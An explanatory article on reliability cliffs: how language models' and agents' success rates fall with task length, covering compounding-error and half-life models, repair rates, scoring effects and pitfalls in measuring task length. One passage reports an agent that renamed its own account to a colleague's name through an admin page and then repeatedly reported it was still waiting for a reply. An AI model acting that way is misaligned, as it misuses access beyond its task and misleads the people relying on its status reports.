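# How language models' reliability falls as tasks get longer

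## What is a reliability cliff, and how is task length measured?

A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Developers also use language models to build agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, such as repairing a program or handling a customer's refund. Both models and agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and the shape of that decline matters to anyone who has tested a system on short tasks and wants to use it on long ones. The success rate can fall steadily, or it can stay high up to some length and then drop sharply, a pattern called a reliability cliff.

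In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on a task where one of them broke down in this way. The model must reach a target a fixed number of steps along a hidden chain. It learns where each node is only by inspecting the one before, so it cannot plan the route in advance. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model that Alibaba released in 2024, reached the target in every run at 2 and 4 steps, in 87% of runs at 8 steps, and in 13% at 16 steps.

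A steady decline would look quite different. A 16-step chain is two 8-step chains laid end to end. If each half went as well as an 8-step chain does on its own, the model would get through both in 0.87 × 0.87 of its runs, which is 76%. The rates in Mittal's table are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests only about fifteen runs at each length, but a true rate of 76% would almost never yield two successes in fifteen. (The model is also two years old, so its scores are a poor guide to current systems. The shape is what matters here.)

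### Models, agents and success curves

Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The *context* is the sequence of tokens a model receives as input at a given moment, and the *context window* is its maximum size. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), models reason less well as the context grows, an effect engineers call context rot, so the effective window is often much smaller than the official one.

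An *agent* is a model that works in a loop. The software around it, called the *scaffold* or harness, gives it the task, runs the tool calls it generates (such as running a command or searching a database) and adds the results to its context. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, testing an agent means testing the model and the scaffold together. A better scaffold can therefore raise the success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, without any change to the model.

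A *success curve* shows the success rate at each task length. *Per-step reliability* is the probability of getting one step right, given that all earlier steps were right. *Hazard* is the corresponding failure rate, the rate at which runs that have gone well so far fail over the next unit of length. The term comes from survival statistics, where it is applied to patients or machine parts. If the hazard is constant, the same proportion of the remaining runs fails at each step. If the first half of Mittal's 16-step chain goes as well as an 8-step chain, 13% of the runs fail in the first eight steps, and 85% of the remaining runs fail in the next eight.

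Success rates often fall somewhat faster or slower than constant hazard predicts, and only a much larger departure counts as a cliff. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) plots success against task duration for ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where constant hazard predicts 33%. The average over all ten models fell less than predicted, from 76.3% to 50.5% rather than to 34%, partly because it combines strong models with weak ones.

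### Capability and reliability

Researchers run the same task repeatedly to measure a system's *capability* (whether it can ever do the task) and its *reliability* (whether it does the task every time).

*pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where automatic tests can pick the one working program out of a heap of broken ones, and the usual way of estimating it comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). A customer whose refund goes wrong is not helped by the thought that another attempt would have gone right. For such work Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed *pass^k*, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Both come from the same record of runs. If a model solves a task in c of n runs, then

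- pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. Take a model that succeeds in five runs out of six. Any four of those runs include a success, so pass@4 is 100%. Only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four runs avoid the failure, so pass^4 is 33%.

The gap persists in the strongest current models, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 136 families of four closely related questions, of a kind that people typically solve in about a minute. The five best models answer 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Each model tries every question four times, which makes sixteen attempts per family. All five models get at least one attempt right in every family, but on average they get all sixteen right in only 85.8% of families. If errors were random, 97% accuracy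 per attempt would give about 61% over sixteen attempts, so the errors must cluster on particular questions.

Agents' results show the same clustering. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed 22 models that each attempted 108 tool-using tasks three times. All three runs succeeded in 12.5% of the pairings of model and task, and none did in 65.0%. The remaining 22.5% were mixed, with some runs succeeding and others failing. Lee calls the failures in this group failures of reliability, because the model was evidently capable of the task. More than three runs per pairing could have moved pairings into the mixed group but not out of it.

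A success rate of 50% can describe very different systems. One might have an even chance of solving every task, while another might always solve half of the tasks and never the rest. Real agents fall in between. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, publishes ongoing measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, it reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this difference matters more in practice than the average success rate. Engineers can guard against a fixed, known set of failures, but not against failures that change from run to run.

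### Measures of task length

The horizontal axis of a success curve gives as much trouble as the vertical one, because researchers count length in several units.

| Measure | What it counts | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent steps | Actions or decisions that each build on earlier ones | Steps differ in size, and studies cut tasks into steps differently |
| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes | A great deal of text can hold few decisions |
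| Lines of code | The size of the program to write or change | A one-line repair can take a day to find |
| Human working time | How long a skilled person needs | People and models struggle with different things |

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that shows how far such measures can disagree. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Instead, it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner" and sent its question to somebody else. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The run was long when measured in actions, with 98, and it lasted 22 minutes. But the two events that mattered, the renaming and the misdirected message, were the only changes the agent made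 to the world outside itself.

The task itself was short: ask, copy, start. Wang and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from the length of an actual run, and note that repeated failures can stretch twenty operations into eighty. Because runs that are going badly take more actions, success will appear to decline with the number of actions taken even where length does no harm. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) avoids this problem by defining length as the smallest number of effective actions an ideal agent would need to finish. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) similarly measures length with a reference solution, and found that across 120 tasks and eight models, success fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest task in a family to the longest.

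Measuring task length in human working time avoids having to define a step. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. This length is a property of the task and is separate from the agent's running time, which is typically several times shorter when the agent succeeds. METR's headline figure, the *time horizon*, is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts a model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

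METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Researchers who measure length in "dependent" steps impose the same requirement, because each step relies on earlier ones.

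### Length, difficulty and the amount of text

Longer tasks tend to be harder in other ways too, and this is the main obstacle to interpreting a success curve. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guideline for people who write tests for agents, distinguishes a task that takes 30 minutes because the agent is working on a hard problem from one that takes 30 minutes because a program is compiling. A task that takes a person little time can still be hard for a machine. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), where agents operate a desktop computer, 76.3% of the tasks rated hard for people were hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of the tasks rated easy. Many of the tasks that were easy for people but hard for agents required close timing between seeing and acting.

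Mixing easy and hard tasks also changes the shape of the curve. Suppose half the tasks in a test are easy, with 90% success at some length, and half are hard, with 10%, so overall success is 50%. If the length doubles and the hazard stays constant within every task, success falls to 81% on the easy half and 1% on the hard half, for an average of 41%. If all the tasks were equally hard, success would fall from 50% to 25%. The curve for the mixed set seems to show a hazard that declines as a task goes on, even though the hazard within each task is constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that many of the curves researchers fit to such data are compatible with a hazard that falls, stays level or rises within each task. A smooth curve over tasks of mixed difficulty is therefore weak evidence that agents don't hit a cliff within individual tasks.

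A cleaner test runs the same task at two lengths. Zhao did this with two open reasoning models in four experiments. In each one, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared.

Some of that harm came from the longer lists that the longer versions put into the prompt, which were the largest single part of the effect. On one model the lists added only 144 tokens, and the context window holds a hundred thousand or more, so a full window cannot be the explanation. Steps and text usually grow together, but not always. A question about a long novel is one step with an enormous context, while sixteen look-ups along a chain may need very little text. A scaffold can also cut or summarise old material during a run, so the total number of tokens in the run may greatly exceed the number in the model's context at any moment.

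### Three meanings of "cliff"

Some apparent cliffs result from how task length is plotted. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of getting each step right. Its chance of completing every step correctly is then 96% for a 4-step task, 85% for 16 steps, 53% for 64 and 8% for 256. Researchers often plot these results on an axis where each mark doubles the length. The curve then looks nearly flat before it plunges, even though the decline is exponential and the last step is no riskier than the first.

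People also use "cliff" to mean the point at which a product stops being useful enough to use, which depends on the user. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable as a system that acts alone. On the 99% curve, a user who accepts 80% success can run tasks of up to 22 steps, while one who needs 99% is limited to a single step.

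In the remaining sense of the term, the system's own hazard jumps. According to *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026), success should fall smoothly as the load on the agent rises if errors simply accumulate, but should stay high and then collapse over a narrow range of load if there is a true transition. The study reports this sharp collapse in three controlled environments, as the agent had to keep track of more things and those things depended more heavily on one another. Changing the model moved the boundary but did not remove it.

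From here on, *cliff* has only this last meaning: success stays high up to some length, then falls much faster than a constant hazard allows. The *breaking point* is the length, or the amount of state to track, at which the fall begins. Qwen2.5-72B shows a cliff on Mittal's chain, with a breaking point roughly between 8 and 16 steps; Mittal tested no length in between. The success rates at four lengths don't show why the fall occurred. Later steps may have become more likely to fail than early ones, or the longer chain may have made every step harder from the start, as happened in Zhao's experiments.

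## How fast does success fall if errors simply compound?

Suppose a task has n steps, every step has to be right, and the system cannot undo a mistake. If the per-step reliability is p throughout, the chance of getting through two steps is p × p, and the chance of getting through the whole task is

S = p^n

where S is the success rate. People often add that errors must be independent of one another. But per-step reliability already takes the earlier steps as right, so the product follows from the rules of probability alone. The real assumptions are that p never changes and that a single error is fatal.

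Taking logarithms gives the length at which success has fallen to any chosen rate s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

Success falls to 50% at 69 steps when p = 0.99 and at 693 steps when p = 0.999. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the formula for this length and draw an optimistic conclusion from it. When p is close to 1, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Improving per-step accuracy from 50% to 60% adds about a third of a step to the 50% length, while improving it from 99% to 99.5% adds 69 steps.

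Sinha and colleagues also ask what per-step reliability a model needs for its 50% length to keep doubling. It needs 50% for a length of 1 step, 71% for 2, 84% for 4, 92% for 8, 96% for 16, 98% for 32 and 99% for 64. Someone who tested only single steps would see the gains shrink from 21 points to about one and might conclude that progress was stalling, even though the model's 50% length doubled each time.

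### The half-life model

Counting steps is awkward when people disagree about what a step is. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gets round this by treating failure as something that can happen at any moment, as a radioactive atom can decay at any moment. Length becomes a continuous quantity t, which Ord measures in human working time, and the hazard is a constant λ:

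S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h = ln(2)/λ is the half-life, the task length at which the success rate is 50%. Ord proposed the model because it roughly matched METR's results, but the mathematics holds for any unit of length.

Under constant hazard, the chance of success doesn't depend on how the task is divided. In Ord's example, an hour of work is equally likely to succeed whether it counts as one task, six ten-minute tasks, or one 20-minute task followed by forty one-minute tasks. The model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply repeat the process to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

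If the hazard rate is constant, an agent that has worked correctly for seven hours is as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just started. Ord remarks that this would be surprising in a system that reasons.

An agent with half-life h has success rate s on tasks of length h × ln(s)/ln(0.5). The right-hand column shows these lengths for a half-life of eight hours.

| Success rate required | Share of the half-life | If the half-life is 8 hours |
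|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 8 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 73 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | 7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 42 seconds |

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a task that takes a full working day is 99% reliable only on tasks of seven minutes or less. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides that length by ten.

### The squaring check

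If the hazard is constant, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, because e^(−2λt) is the square of e^(−λt). Constant hazard can therefore be tested without fitting a curve, by comparing the success rates at one length and at twice that length. Success is falling faster than it would under constant hazard if the rate at the longer length is below the square of the rate at the shorter one, and more slowly if it is above.

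Under constant hazard, doubling a task's length can lower success by at most 25 percentage points. Success falls from S to S², and the loss, S − S², equals 0.25 − (S − 0.5)², so it reaches 25 points only when success falls from 50% to 25%. Qwen2.5-72B lost 74 points when it went from 8 to 16 steps on Mittal's chain, which constant hazard cannot explain. Quadrupling the length can lower success by at most 47 points.

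The 25-point limit is a rough version of the check and misses some steep declines. A fall from 90% to 70% is 20 points, which is within the limit, but constant hazard predicts a fall only to 81%, the square of 90%.

A small number of runs can also mislead. Suppose a model's true success rates at two task lengths are 50% and 25%, and a researcher runs it fifteen times at each length. The standard error of the measured drop is about 17 points, so roughly one such experiment in six would show a drop of 42 points or more instead of the true 25. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 175 runs at each length.

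The check also assumes that the first half of the long task is as hard as the short task on its own. In Zhao's experiments, models did worse on the same early steps when those steps were part of a longer task, so this assumption can be false. A failed check may therefore mean either that later steps are riskier or that the longer task is harder throughout.

Zhao offers a version that separates the two. It records whether each run is still correct at the halfway point and again at the end, then compares the success rate at the end with the square of the halfway rate. Both rates come from the same long task, so the comparison doesn't depend on how the model would have done on a shorter one. Zhao tried this on chains of simple arithmetic where each calculation uses the previous result. On 48-step chains, Qwen3-8B's success rate at the end was 49.5 percentage points below the squared halfway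 rate. On 96-step chains, gpt-oss-20b's was 13.2 points below. The second half was therefore riskier than the first for at least some of the chains.

Averaging over tasks of different difficulty can't produce a shortfall like this. If every task has a constant hazard, averaging raises success at the longer length above the square of success at the shorter length, and the 25-point limit still holds.

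### LeCun's argument against generating text token by token

The best-known use of the compounding formula applies it to single tokens. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks then at Meta and New York University, argued in his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) that models which write one token after another are "doomed". He reasoned that every token has some probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He added on his slide that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he later made the same case in New York, this time with the words "assuming independence of errors" in the materials.

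Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, uses the formula to calculate a half-life of about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% per token, and about 700 tokens, or roughly a page of text, at 0.1%. Models regularly write coherent text many pages long, so either their error rate is far below 0.1% or the formula doesn't describe them.

Whether the formula gives the success rate depends on what e means. If e is the chance of an ordinary slip, the formula gives the chance of an answer with no slips, which is the success rate only if every slip is fatal. If e is the chance of a token after which no continuation could be correct, the formula is sound as long as e is constant. But e may then be tiny, because a model that reasons in writing can usually write that its last line was wrong and try again. If one token in a million is unrecoverable, the success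 rate halves every 693,000 tokens. LeCun's slide gives no value for e, so we can't use the formula to predict the length at which errors become a problem.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun calls independence "a very strong assumption". Fridman asked whether a model might be pulled back towards the truth because the truth is well represented in its training data. LeCun answered that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but the remaining possible prompts are too numerous to cover. His answer gives a reason to expect bad answers to unusual questions, but it doesn't show that errors accumulate within a single answer.

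A defender of LeCun makes a better argument in the discussion around *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A model that has learned only by imitating human text is prepared for contexts that look like human text, but each token it generates takes the context slightly further from that. When a model comments on a chess game, for example, it may write that a queen has been captured when it hasn't, a mistake that chess books don't make, and then carry on as if the capture had happened. The defender adds that even halving the error rate "merely doubles" the length of coherent text. Sinha and colleagues use the same arithmetic but see the result as good news.

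A critic in that discussion replied that models revise wrong estimates when they reason in writing, so the chance of a wrong answer can fall as the text gets longer. The defender then offered a proof that long samples from a model become exponentially improbable as human text. The proof is valid, but improbable text can still be correct, since nearly any new essay is improbable too. The defender's remaining argument is that a model that has rarely seen mistakes followed by corrections in training may not learn to correct its own. Developers have since begun training models on the models' own attempts as well as on human text, which gives the models practice at correcting their mistakes.

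### Errors that the system can repair

Miranda proposes replacing LeCun's formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track. At each step, a run that is on track goes wrong with probability e, and a run that is off track gets back with probability r. The chance of being on track after n steps is

S(n) = r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)^n

The last term shrinks towards zero, so success levels off at r/(e + r). With an error rate (e) of 1% and a 10% chance of repair (r) at each step, it levels off at about 91%.

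Assuming that every mistake can be repaired is too optimistic for most real work, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Suppose instead that an agent makes errors on 1% of steps and immediately repairs 90% of them, but any other error ruins the task. The rate of fatal errors is then 0.1% per step, and success again falls exponentially, with a half-life of 693 steps, compared with 69 if every error were fatal. The table compares these cases at the same 1% error rate.

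| Steps | No repair | Nine in ten errors repaired, the rest fatal | No error fatal, 10% chance of repair per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 85% | 98% | 92% |
| 64 | 53% | 94% | 91% |
| 256 | 8% | 77% | 91% |
| 1,024 | under 0.01% | 36% | 91% |

Models can correct some of their own errors, but as long as a fixed share of errors can't be repaired, success still falls exponentially with task length. Correction lengthens the half-life, which is the task length at which success drops to 50%.

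How often do agents recover in practice? Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that operated websites and desktop software. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52%, without outside help, and often within a few steps. In 172 of those cases the agent gave no clear sign of having noticed the error. The share varied a good deal between models, from 33% for GPT-5 on web tasks to 66% for the best of the others on desktop tasks. If the remaining errors were all fatal, a repair rate of 52% would roughly double the half-life, about as much as halving the error rate would. (Most of these models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.)

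Agents that operate software can see the results of their actions, and recovering from errors is harder without that feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning when they review it without an outside check, and sometimes make it worse. Models that make fewer errors don't necessarily fix a larger share of them. In one comparison of older models that the survey cites, GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and fixed 26.8% of its own errors. The strongest model was right 94% of the time and fixed 16.7%, perhaps because its few remaining errors were the hardest ones.

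Feedback helps only if the agent acts on it. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error. The study covered only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents catch their mistakes in time, but it does suggest that many fatal errors could have been repaired.

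An unrepaired error may also cause more errors. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches this with a simple recurrence, in which each earlier error adds a fixed amount c to the chance of failing at every later step. If the chance of failure starts at q, then at step t it is about

q × (1 + c)^(t−1)

With q at 1% and c at 2 percentage points, the error rate doubles by step 36. The study doesn't fit this formula to data, though Sinha and colleagues found in experiments that models make more mistakes after seeing their own. Under all-or-nothing scoring, this effect doesn't change the success rate, because a run has already failed by the time its context contains an error that could mislead the model. The effect does harm when the run could still have recovered from that error.

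### Steps of unequal importance

If steps differ in reliability, the success rate is still the product of the per-step rates, but a single bad step can lower it more than all the others combined. Suppose a task has 99 steps that each succeed 99.9% of the time and one that succeeds half the time. The 99 reliable steps alone would give a 91% success rate, and the hard step lowers it to 45%. If every task above a certain length contains such a step and shorter tasks don't, the success rate will drop sharply at that length, even though the model doesn't change as it works.

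The opposite possibility, that most steps hardly matter, is the basis of another reply to LeCun. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only a few tokens are decisive, such as factual claims and logical connectives, while grammar and the surrounding text largely determine the rest. With m decisive tokens out of n, their formula is

S ≈ (1 − e_key)^m × (1 − e_non)^(n−m)

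where e_key is the error rate on decisive tokens and e_non is the much lower rate on the others. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. Suppose the model gets 1% of decisive tokens wrong and never errs on the others. A 1,000-token answer then contains 90 decisive tokens and is correct 40% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens were decisive, it would be correct 0.004% of the time.

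That is a huge difference, but the curve is still exponential. If decisive tokens are always 9% of the text, the half-life merely rises from 69 tokens to 766. To change the shape, the number of decisive tokens has to grow more slowly than the text does. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest three ways this might happen:

- If the number grows with the logarithm of the length, each doubling adds the same number of decisive tokens, so it multiplies success by the same factor instead of squaring it.
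- If the number grows with the square root of the length, it takes a fourfold increase in length to square the success rate.
- If the number stops growing, success stops falling.

They acknowledge that they argue for these patterns from supporting evidence and have not fitted them to success curves. They also describe the share of decisive tokens as "small and stable". A stable share would rule out all three patterns, because each requires the share to shrink as the text gets longer.

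The reply is more convincing for prose than for agents' work. A long essay may well depend on a few early choices, but every look-up in Mittal's hidden chain must be right, so doubling the length doubles the number of chances to go wrong.

### A hazard that rises or falls

The remaining assumption is that the hazard stays the same from beginning to end. The usual way to relax it is the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to describe how machine parts fail:

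S(t) = exp(−(t/a)^k)

Here a, the scale, is the task length at which success is 37%, and k sets the shape of the curve. This k is unrelated to the one in pass@k.

If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to the half-life model. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, which could happen if most failures come from misunderstanding the task at the start. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it might when the agent has more and more to keep track of. Doubling the task length raises the success rate to the power 2^k, so it squares the success rate only when k is 1.

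The table gives the success rate at several lengths, each expressed as a multiple of the length at which success is 50%.

| Length | k = 0.6 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84% | 93% | 99.3% | 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 71% | 84% | 96% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 35% | 25% | 6% | under 0.01% |

With k = 4, success drops sharply around the 50% length, from 96% at half that length to practically zero at twice that length. With k = 0.6, there is no such drop, but the model is noticeably unreliable even on short tasks.

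In February 2026, Ord replaced the constant hazard with a Weibull curve in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, with k about 0.6 for AI agents. Zhao's proof about mixed tasks applies here too, so a k fitted across many different tasks is only a lower bound on the k within each task.

The choice of k matters most to people who need high reliability. Take two agents that both succeed on half of all eight-hour tasks, one with k = 1 (constant hazard) and the other with k = 0.6. On four-hour tasks their success rates are 71% and 63%, close enough that a small test might not distinguish them. But the 99% length is seven minutes for the first agent and only 25 seconds for the second, which fails about 5% of the time on seven-minute tasks.

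## How can measurement create a cliff or hide one?

The shape of a success curve depends on the model, but also on the scoring rule, the choice of tasks and the number of runs. Any of these measurement choices can make a steady decline look like a cliff, or the reverse.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Many tests of long tasks use all-or-nothing scoring, which counts a task as failed if any part of it is wrong. If a task has 20 parts and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task in 12% of attempts. A model that gets each part right 98% of the time completes it in 67%, so a gain of 8 percentage points per part raises the score by 55 points.

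The same thing happens when one model attempts longer tasks. If accuracy stays at 98% per part, the success rate falls from 67% on 20 parts to 45% on 40, as constant hazard predicts. If accuracy per part slips to 95% on the longer task, the success rate falls to 13%. All-or-nothing scoring can turn a slight drop in accuracy per part into a cliff, but it can't produce a cliff while that accuracy holds steady.

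The scoring makes Qwen2.5-72B's drop on Mittal's hidden chain look more abrupt, but the model also became less reliable per step on longer chains. If every step in a chain is equally reliable, its results imply an error rate of about 2% per step on 8-step chains and 12% on 16-step chains.

Partial credit can do the opposite and hide a cliff. A model that always gets the first eight steps right and every later step wrong would average 100% credit on 8-step tasks, 50% on 16-step tasks and 25% on 32-step tasks. This looks like a gradual decline, even though the model always fails abruptly at step nine. Recording where the first error occurs avoids both problems.

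### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have debated scoring effects mostly in relation to model size rather than task length. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these jumps in performance came from the choice of metric.

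The table illustrates this argument with a five-digit answer and four imaginary models of increasing size, assuming that errors on different digits are independent.

| Accuracy per digit | All five digits right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 3 |
| 60% | 8% | 2 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

In the middle column, an ability seems to appear suddenly, while the right-hand column shows steady progress. On a 50-question test, the weakest model would more likely than not score zero.

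Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring, from exact match to the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. The leaps became smooth improvements. With more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, in line with the compounding formula.

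Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. Two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that an earlier hand-labelled list called emergent. One was exact match, and the other was a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks if the model's top choice is right and none otherwise. They concluded that some reported leaps were artefacts, but did not rule out real ones.

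Later work suggests this caution was right. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a reply by Du and colleagues, who found that abilities appear once a model's average error in predicting its training text falls to a certain level, and that this threshold remains under continuous metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during training in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. Barez, Wu and colleagues survey the evidence in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported leaps but not all, and that researchers still can't say which leaps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

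A model that improves abruptly during training could still decline smoothly on longer tasks, so none of this settles whether reliability really falls off a cliff as tasks get longer. But the method of rescoring the same outputs part by part also applies to task length. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends it along with other checks, such as varying the prompts and separating tasks by difficulty.

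### Output limits, broken tasks and thin data

Developers and testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may write. On the arithmetic chains that Zhao used, Qwen3-8B wrote about 195 tokens per step on 48-step tasks, under a limit of roughly 32,000. At that rate the limit leaves room for about 165 steps. A model that never made a mistake would still drop from 100% to zero at that point. (Researchers have disputed whether a limit of this kind explains a well-known collapse on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.)

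Testers can find out how much a limit matters by counting the affected runs separately. In Zhao's experiment with gpt-oss-20b, 69 of 800 runs on the 96-step version gave no readable answer, 21 of them because they hit the limit. With all 69 counted as failures, the two versions differed by 31.5 points in accuracy on the first 48 steps. Even if all 69 had got those steps right, the gap would have been at least 22.8 points, so most of the effect was real. Testers don't always handle such runs in the same way, and *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) warns that identical behaviour can receive different scores under different reporting rules.

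Broken test items can also make reliability appear to fall as tasks get longer. Suppose each requirement in a task has a 1% chance of having a faulty check that rejects correct work. A flawless agent would pass 90% of tasks with 10 requirements but only 37% of tasks with 100. If every item above a certain size is impossible, scores drop to zero beyond that size regardless of the agent's ability, which creates a false cliff.

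When a person completes a task, we know the task is possible, but such evidence can be scarce for hard tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human completion times for 29% of its 228 tasks, in some cases because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

A false cliff can also appear where a test changes from one kind of task to another. Suppose a model has a half-life of 16 hours on a test's shorter tasks and one hour on its longer ones. If the change comes at a task length just over four hours, the model succeeds on 84% of four-hour tasks and 0.4% of eight-hour tasks, although the hazard is constant within every task. METR's original test had a milder version of this problem. It combined 66 single-step tasks of up to 30 seconds with a separate collection of longer ones, and *Measuring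 AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes a jump in success rates where the two sets meet.

Measuring task length by human working time can distort the curve even without a join. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises fairly steadily with length elsewhere. Some models' success rates therefore stay nearly level across that range and then fall. This could be mistaken for a breaking point at 30 minutes, but it reflects how difficulty varies across the tasks, not a change in the model after half an hour's worth of work.

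Tests at widely spaced lengths don't show how reliability falls between them. An agent with a half-life of 100 steps succeeds on 93% of 10-step tasks and 0.1% of 1,000-step tasks. Those two results alone could fit either a steady decline or a cliff.

Running few trials at each length can also flatten both ends of the measured curve. With 20 trials, a model whose true success rate is 95% has a 36% chance of a perfect score, and one whose true rate is 5% has a 36% chance of scoring zero. A gradual decline can then look like a plateau followed by total collapse. Data become insufficient first at the high-success end. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task and could not confidently measure the task length at which success is 95%.

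### Averages that hide cliffs

Suppose a test contains ten families of tasks, each including every length. In each family, the model completes every task up to a breaking point and none longer. The breaking points are 0.6, 1.9, 3.3, 5, 6.9, 9.2, 12, 16, 22 and 35 hours of human working time.

| Task length | Families completed | Average success | Constant hazard, half-life of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
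| 1 hour | 9 | 90% | 92% |
| 2 hours | 8 | 80% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 70% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 32 hours | 1 | 10% | 6% |

The average is close to an exponential curve, even though the model does not decline gradually on anything. Barez and colleagues describe a similar theory about training, in which a model learns each skill abruptly, but its average error falls smoothly because some skills appear in the data more often than others.

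Repeated runs show that the tasks don't all have the same constant hazard. In this example, two runs of the same task always have the same outcome, so both succeed on 50% of eight-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, both would succeed only 25% of the time.

Real results lie between these extremes. Across METR's tasks and 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian calculate that all runs would have the same outcome in about 60% of sets of repeated runs if success depended only on the system and the length of the task. The actual figure was 83%. Tasks of the same length must therefore differ greatly in difficulty for the same system, which fits METR's finding that GPT-5 always solves some tasks and never solves others. But the agreement between runs doesn't by itself prove there are hidden cliffs, because some tasks may be harder throughout.

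Zhao shows how to get more out of repeated runs. Suppose the hazard within each task follows a Weibull curve with the same shape k, and tasks differ only by a difficulty factor Z. One run then succeeds with probability exp(−Z × t^k), leaving out a constant. Two runs both succeed with probability

exp(−2Z × t^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t)^k)

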